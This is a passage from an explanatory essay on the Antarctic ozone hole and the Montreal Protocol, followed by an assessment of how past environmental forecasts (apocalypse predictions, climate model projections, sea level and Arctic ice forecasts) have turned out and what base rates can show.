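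In 1986 Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, proposed an explanation with Rowland and two colleagues. The stratosphere gets cold enough during the dark Antarctic winter for thin clouds to form, and a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps the cold air. The two stable compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Luisa and Mario Molina then found a cycle that doesn't need single oxygen atoms. Two ClO molecules join, and sunlight breaks the pair apart, freeing both chlorine atoms.

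The 1974 article had left out this kind of reaction on particles. Because the models lacked it, more careful measurements of the reactions they included could not have revealed the hole.

The two serious rival explanations were that winds were bringing up ozone-poor air from below and that a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides. Each theory implied something different about the air inside the hole, so measurements could distinguish between them. In August and September 1987 NASA flew two research aircraft into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile.

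| Explanation | What the air should contain | What the aircraft found |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine freed on cloud particles | Very high levels of ClO | More than 100 times the usual level |
| Winds from below | Plenty of nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground | Little, so the air had been sinking |
| Solar activity | Plenty of nitrogen oxides | Very little |

On the August flights, chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose sharply as the plane crossed into the vortex, while ozone had hardly changed. By mid-September, ozone had fallen steeply in the same air. The sequence mattered as much as the levels because it showed that the chlorine was in place before the ozone fell, so the theory had passed a test on data not used to develop it.

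### The manufacturers' objections

DuPont, the largest producer, and the rest of the industry fought regulation for over a decade. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, DuPont promised to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It argued that governments should wait until then.

The industry obviously had an interest in doubt, but that doesn't settle whether its objections were good, and several of them were.

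| Objection | How it held up |
|---|---|
| Nobody had measured any loss of ozone | True until the 1980s, but the theory itself implied a loss too small to detect |
| The models were too simple | Correct, although the simplification hid the worst damage |
| Something near the ground might be destroying CFCs | Reasonable in 1974; measurements then showed the gases building up about as fast as expected |
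| Volcanoes emit more chlorine | Misleading, because rain removes most volcanic chlorine before it reaches the stratosphere |
| Substitutes were worse | Partly true; the cheapest alternative propellants were flammable |

The objection that no one had measured an ozone loss is the weakest, although it sounds the strongest. In 1976 the Academy thought that past releases had removed about 0.5% of the ozone, while natural variation was 5% either way. A loss that small would be expected to go undetected, so the failure to find one was not evidence against the theory.

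The industry's error was to treat every uncertainty as a reason to expect less harm. An incomplete model can miss reactions that protect ozone as well as reactions that destroy it, so doubt about the models should have widened the range of expected losses in both directions. Government reviewers made the same mistake for less selfish reasons. The British government calculated that delaying a complete halt to emissions from 1979 to 1983 would raise the maximum loss only from 0.5% to 0.6%, and the European Commission concluded from this that a five-year delay was acceptable. The Academy had similarly calculated in 1976 that a two-year delay would destroy at most a further sixth of 1% of the ozone. Both calculations were correct for the models used, but the ozone hole appears once chlorine passes a threshold, which it did around 1980, so the damage from waiting was not proportional to the extra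 chlorine.

Companies with a stake in the outcome also did useful work. A DuPont scientist ran one of the six models in the 1985 assessment. In 1989, fifteen CFC producers sponsored a study in which more than 50 scientists examined the safety of substitutes. The official ozone assessment produced that year with help from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, drew on this study.

### Why governments acted in 1987

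American regulators acted before the ozone hole was discovered. In 1976 the Academy saw no need for immediate regulation, but within a month of its report regulators began announcing plans to phase out CFC sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants. Japan and most of Europe did not follow. Negotiators signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, but could agree only on research and the exchange of information.

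Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. It required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999. The mission's scientists announced their first results two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had left the Antarctic hole aside because nobody could yet say what had caused it. The treaty therefore formally rested on the same disputed models, whose forecasts of ozone loss had ranged from 2% to 16.5%, though the hole very likely influenced the mood of the talks.

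The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the 1974 warning, though *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* calls it an "immediate global response." Governments did act before the proof was complete, for good reasons that didn't depend on which estimate was right.

Waiting for a measurable loss of ozone would have taken too long. Scientists in 1980 put the smallest detectable loss at between 2% and 5%. If ozone had followed a smooth curve through the Academy's 1976 figures, a 3.5% loss after 50 years and 7% eventually, the loss would have reached 2% after about 24 years and 5% after about 90. Ozone would then have kept falling even if production had stopped that day, because the gases already released would still have been drifting upwards. Physics Today reported in 1975 that ozone would reach its lowest point ten or more years after emissions stopped, and that some of the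 effect could last a century.

The expected harm was also large even at the bottom of the range of ozone loss. The Academy estimated in 1982 that each 1% fall in ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If cases rise in proportion to the loss, a 2% loss would cause 24,000 to 60,000 more, and a 16.5% loss roughly 200,000 to 500,000.

By comparison, the first cuts were cheap. In the mid-1970s non-essential sprays such as deodorants and hair products accounted for more than half of the world's CFC releases, and home refrigerators for less than 1%. Negotiators therefore had estimates of both the harm and the cost, which is more than a burden-of-proof argument like Rahmstorf's about the Atlantic circulation provides. Industry opposition had also weakened, and by 1986 DuPont supported international limits. American firms had already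 lost the aerosol market at home, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors.

The treaty made an early decision less risky because it required regular scientific assessments and let governments change the limits in response. If the theory had proved wrong, they could have relaxed the controls at modest cost. Instead, a panel of scientists reported in March 1988 that ozone had also fallen over the populated northern latitudes, and DuPont announced the same month that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

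### The world without the treaty

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, simulated what would have happened if CFC production had grown by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and ozone holes lasted all year over both poles. In the 2050s the air high above the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica, and ozone there collapsed. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern summers.

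These figures are a projection, and the scenario behind them deserves the same scrutiny as RCP8.5. Growth of 3% a year was modest compared with the early 1970s, when releases were rising by about 10% a year, but it multiplies production more than tenfold in 80 years. Governments would surely have intervened once people in the middle latitudes were getting sunburned in minutes, so the 67% figure is better read as the result of never intervening than as the likely outcome without the treaty. The simulation's cloud chemistry is much better supported than its growth rate, because scientists have observed that chemistry over Antarctica every spring for four decades.

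### Recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. Since peaking around 2000, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The decline is slow because the molecules last so long, as Molina and Rowland pointed out in 1974.

The UN-backed assessment of 2022 projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

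The size of the Antarctic hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress towards these dates. In 2025 it was among the smallest in decades, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had hardly changed between the two years, but weak weather systems in 2026 had left the polar vortex unusually strong and wide (NOAA, 2026). Newman estimated that the same weather at the chemical levels of 2000 would have made the hole up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

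An exemption in the treaty is a more serious threat to the dates. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are slowing the recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

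## How past environmental forecasts have turned out

People remember the forecasts that went badly wrong and the few that came strikingly true, like the warning about ozone loss, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often such forecasts succeed. A better guide would be a large set of forecasts, including the dull ones, gathered by a fixed rule and then scored. Researchers have tried this several times and found anywhere from none to most of them correct, largely because they collected different kinds of forecasts.

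### The 79 predictions of apocalypse

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University gathered 79 predictions of climate-caused catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed by the end of 2020, and none of those catastrophes had happened. Rode and Fischbeck were mainly interested in how people communicate such forecasts and how failed ones affect public trust.

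About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty, according to the university's announcement, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their predictions, and non-scientists in less than half. Rode and Fischbeck also counted web search results and found that predictions without stated uncertainty were more visible, so the public tends to hear more from less qualified forecasters. They advise scientists to regularly make smaller, shorter-term forecasts with stated uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate each forecaster is.

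The average prediction from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away, and the average one since then put it 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck take this to mean that the apocalypse is always about 20 years off. But the individual predictions vary widely. Only 11 date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 that have expired were made later, with deadlines of 20 years or less. If those 37 deadlines averaged 8 years, the 31 still pending would have to average about 37 years. The expired predictions are therefore mostly the short-range ones, and the longer-range ones have not yet been tested.

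The announcement gives no rule for choosing what went on the list, and no rule could remove one bias. If a forecast of the end of civilisation came true, nobody would be left to record it. A list of such forecasts would therefore show 48 failures out of 48 whether the danger was one in a million or one in three. Forecasters who called the end nearly certain, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did, were still wrong. People would survive to record a partial disaster, but they would probably consider the forecast a good one and leave it off a list of apocalypses.

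Some of the predictions are also hard to score. Prince Charles, for example, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted in time. A warning that ten years remain to prevent a collapse is about when the collapse becomes unavoidable, which may be long before it happens. An uneventful eleventh year therefore doesn't refute the warning, and no event that year could confirm it.

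### Climate models since 1970

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections with temperatures up to 2017. They found 14 of these in 11 papers by searching for work from before the early 1990s that gave paths for both global temperature and carbon dioxide. The search criteria didn't depend on whether a projection came true, so successes and failures were equally likely to be included. The other three were the main projections from the first three IPCC reports.

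A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 passed.

This test also fails a projection that has the physics right but assumed the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each model warmed for a given radiative forcing, or amount of extra trapped energy:

warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

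A doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

| | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 1 |

In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published the best-known projection on the list. Its middle scenario, which they thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But the forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality. Adjusting for this (1.54 / 1.27) leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. Part of that excess arises because the model figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea, which rises a little more slowly.

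The record is good, but it makes the projections look slightly better than they were. Four of the ten that passed the first test came from 1970s models with two errors that offset each other: they assumed that the air warms without any delay from the ocean, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. A wide interval also makes the test easy to pass. The 2001 IPCC projection was scored on only 16 years of data, and its skill could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average for all the projections was 0.69. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, works at the NASA institute that produced the 1988 projection, but the team published its data and code, as RealClimate notes, so anyone can check the scoring.

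Global average temperature is also one of the easier things to forecast, because local ups and downs cancel out and the average responds fairly smoothly to forcing. Discussing the list of apocalypses, Fischbeck argues that much of climate science is solid, but that forecasters often go wrong when they go from a change in the climate to its consequences, which depend on how people adapt. The 14 out of 17 result is a good reason to trust projections of warming, but a much weaker reason to trust forecasts of the damage it will cause.

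### Sea level after thirty years

Sea level is harder to project than temperature because it depends on ice sheets. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and satellites have since measured a rise of 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm short, it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm. These errors may not keep offsetting each other, because the ice sheets' contribution could grow the most.

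Regional sea-level projections have held up too. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that they agreed with satellite measurements, within a 90% interval, over 96% of the ocean's area, though they were too high in some regions and too low in others.

Projections of sea-level rise by 2100 are less settled. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) compiled 74 studies published since 1983. Central estimates have stayed fairly similar, but in studies that gave a range, the upper estimates went from 1.3–1.8 m in the 1980s to 0.6–0.9 m by 2007 and 0.5–2.5 m after 2013. The IPCC's range also narrowed and then moved back up.

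| IPCC report | Projected rise by the end of the century | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 m | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 1996 | 0.13–0.94 m | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | 5–95% across scenarios |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | Likely range across scenarios |

The 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrow mainly because it left out rapid ice flow, and its upper end rose again when the next report included some of that flow. A forecast whose range shrinks over the years has not necessarily become more reliable.

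### Ice-free Arctic summers by the 2010s

Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when less than a million square kilometres of sea ice remains at the September minimum. In 2008 Canadian researchers forecast that this would happen by 2015, according to Hakai Magazine's *For the Melting Arctic, Fuzzy Forecasts Are the Best We Can Do*. Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer with the US Navy, published research suggesting that the summer ice could disappear as early as 2016. Carbon Brief reported that a Guardian blog's headline presented this as the Navy's prediction.

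In June 2015 the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams forecast 0.98 million square kilometres of Arctic sea ice for that September. The actual figure was 4.6 million, according to the blog Climate Lab Book. Wadhams later told the Guardian that the central Arctic would be free of summer ice within a year or two.

The Arctic sea ice minimum in September 2026 was 4.60 million square kilometres, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). That is about the same as in 2015, and the Arctic would have to lose almost four-fifths of that ice to count as ice-free. Still, the ice has declined since satellite records began. Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) reports that the 20 lowest minimums on record are those of the last 20 years and that a typical minimum is now 34% below the early 1980s average, but it finds no significant trend since 2007.

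Gavin Schmidt argues in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) that Wadhams and Maslowski based their dates only on extending an exponential curve. The curve steepened with the record lows of 2007 and 2012, and then the ice stopped following it. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins told Science Feedback, a site where researchers review news coverage, that the vast majority of experts had disagreed with both forecasts when they were made. In climate models, the first ice-free summer under high emissions comes around the middle of the century at the earliest, according to another Science Feedback review. The flat stretch since 2007 is as poor a basis for extrapolation as the steep one before it, and it doesn't show that the ice has stopped declining.

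### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that scientists "err on the side of least drama", at least in the large assessments. This contrasts with the failed Arctic forecasts and the 48 expired predictions of apocalypse, which suggest that environmental scientists exaggerate. The paper's explanation is that the profession values restraint and treats emotion as a threat to judgement, so scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Statistical conventions add to this caution by guarding more strongly against false alarms than against missed effects. Outside critics, who often accuse scientists of alarmism, also make them more cautious.

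Brysse and colleagues support this with published comparisons of IPCC projections and later observations, and with interviews of ozone and ice-sheet scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures they put in the reports. Much of the paper's other evidence concerns trends that have continued for more than a decade since, and some of that evidence now looks weaker.

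| Evidence in 2013 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| From 1993 to 2006 the sea rose over 50% faster than the IPCC's 2001 report projected | The 1996 projection was only about 1 cm low after 30 years, though more than 2 cm low on ice sheets |
| Arctic summer ice was shrinking faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated | No significant trend since 2007 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions were near the top of the IPCC's scenarios | Emissions flattened and fell below the highest scenario |
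| The 2007 sea-level range left out rapid ice flow | The 2013 report raised the range |

The strongest evidence that the IPCC leans toward caution is its treatment of the ice sheets. The models used for its 2007 report could not reproduce the speed of recent changes in West Antarctica, so the IPCC assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate. Brysse and colleagues note that this was the least alarming of several options, which included presenting the figures as a probable lower limit, and that groups trying to reach consensus may lean this way more than individual scientists do. Garner and colleagues also found that the IPCC's upper figures were generally lower than those of individual studies. They suggest that this may reflect caution, but also that the IPCC often reports a narrower part of the distribution. The two effects are hard to separate, because a "likely" range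 has a lower top than a 5–95% range even when scientists agree completely.

A false alarm can make scientists more cautious. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because its aircraft had found high levels of the chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the clouds needed for the reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after a long cold spell, the Arctic lost about as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years.

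Schmidt is unconvinced by the theory. Schmidt thinks the examples show that scientists prefer results they can calculate, and that they should attach clearer conditions to their predictions. Plenty of scientists, including Wadhams, make dramatic forecasts, and their critics objected to weak physics rather than to drama. In a reply below the article, "stefan" partly defends the theory, calling such forecasters exceptions and pointing out that scientists risk ridicule by making bold claims but little by staying in the mainstream.

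The two sides may be describing different people. Brysse and colleagues studied mainly the IPCC's volumes on physical science, which large groups write, while Wadhams and most others whose forecasts famously failed wrote alone or in small teams. Even for the assessments, the theory rests on few cases. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they reviewed cover a small share of all climate projections, and that the first IPCC report, in 1990, projected more warming and sea-level rise than occurred. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction in their larger collection of temperature projections. So a reader has some reason to suspect that an assessment understates a poorly understood process, such as the flow of ice, but no reason to add a margin to every figure in it. The theory gives no support to a new paper that goes far beyond the assessments.

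Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) argue in *Betting on the best case* that climate research gives too little attention to higher levels of warming. If so, scientists may be unprepared for a bad outcome even when their projections are accurate.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of catastrophe can turn out wrong because people acted on it. Governments restricted CFCs after scientists warned of ozone loss, for example, and most of the predicted damage never happened. Someone compiling a list of failed predictions would count that warning as an error. But any forecaster whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the damage, so that claim needs to be tested.

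The correction that Hausfather and colleagues used provides a test, which involves running the original model with what people actually did and checking whether the result matches what actually happened. Suppose a model implies that a lake will lose 10% of its oxygen for every 100 tonnes of fertiliser that washes into it each year. Its makers expect 500 tonnes a year and forecast a 50% loss. The table shows three ways that forecast could fail.

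| Fertiliser that reached the lake | Loss the model gives for that amount | Observed loss | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 20% | 20% | Nothing in the model; farmers used less |
| 200 tonnes | 20% | 5% | Farmers used less, but the model also exaggerated |
| 500 tonnes | 50% | 20% | The model was wrong |

Even in the first row, the warning deserves credit only if it was the reason farmers used less fertiliser, and they might have used less because the price rose. The 1992 Arctic forecast is similar, since the chemistry was right but the weather, which no warning could influence, prevented the ozone hole.

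Hansen's 1988 projection shows how the two kinds of failure can mix. Much of the excess warming it projected came from overestimating methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes CFCs. CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone, so the ozone treaty probably prevented some of the projected warming. Preventive action doesn't explain why the predicted dates for Arctic ice loss were wrong. Carbon dioxide kept accumulating and no one took any action that could have saved the ice by 2015, yet most of it was still there.

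Many forecasts can't be tested by rerunning them with corrected inputs, because they have no inputs that could be corrected. The curve that projected the collapse of fisheries by 2048 depends only on the number of years since 1950, so it can't account for the quotas that governments later set. A forecaster who wants credit for helping to prevent a catastrophe has to specify beforehand which action would change the result and by how much.

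### What a base rate can and can't tell a reader

A base rate is the share of past cases of some kind that turned out a given way. It is a useful starting point because readers then consider how similar forecasts have usually turned out before they consider how convincing the new one sounds. Suppose one in 20 forecasts of a certain kind has come true, which is odds of 1 to 19. If an independent group with its own data then gets the same result, and such a confirmation is six times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, the odds become 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. If other papers only repeat the original, the probability stays at 5%, however many there are.

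It can be hard to decide which past forecasts to compare a new one with. A forecast that the Atlantic circulation will collapse around mid-century could belong with the 79 predicted apocalypses, none of which has come true, or with the 17 temperature projections, most of which did well. It predicts a disaster by a date, like the first group, and concerns the climate, like the second. The forecaster's method is probably a better guide than the subject. For example, the failed dates for an ice-free Arctic summer came from extending a curve, whereas the models that put it decades later calculated the physics.

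The risk of catastrophe could still be serious even though all 48 expired predictions failed. If they had been independent and fairly chosen, 48 failures would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 6%. Few people would board a plane with a 6% chance of crashing. Even that limit doesn't apply to warnings about the end of civilisation, because if one had come true, we would probably not be here to list it.

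Climate models have a good record, but it covers at most 47 years of fairly steady warming. It can't show how well the same physics would predict an ice sheet or an ocean current crossing a threshold that no one has seen it cross.

A trustworthy base rate requires forecasts recorded before the outcome is known. In the Arctic project to which Wadhams submitted the 2015 forecast, for example, research teams send in their methods and estimates of the September ice each summer, and the estimates can be checked against the observed ice within months. Catastrophes are too rare for readers to learn much from such a record within a lifetime.
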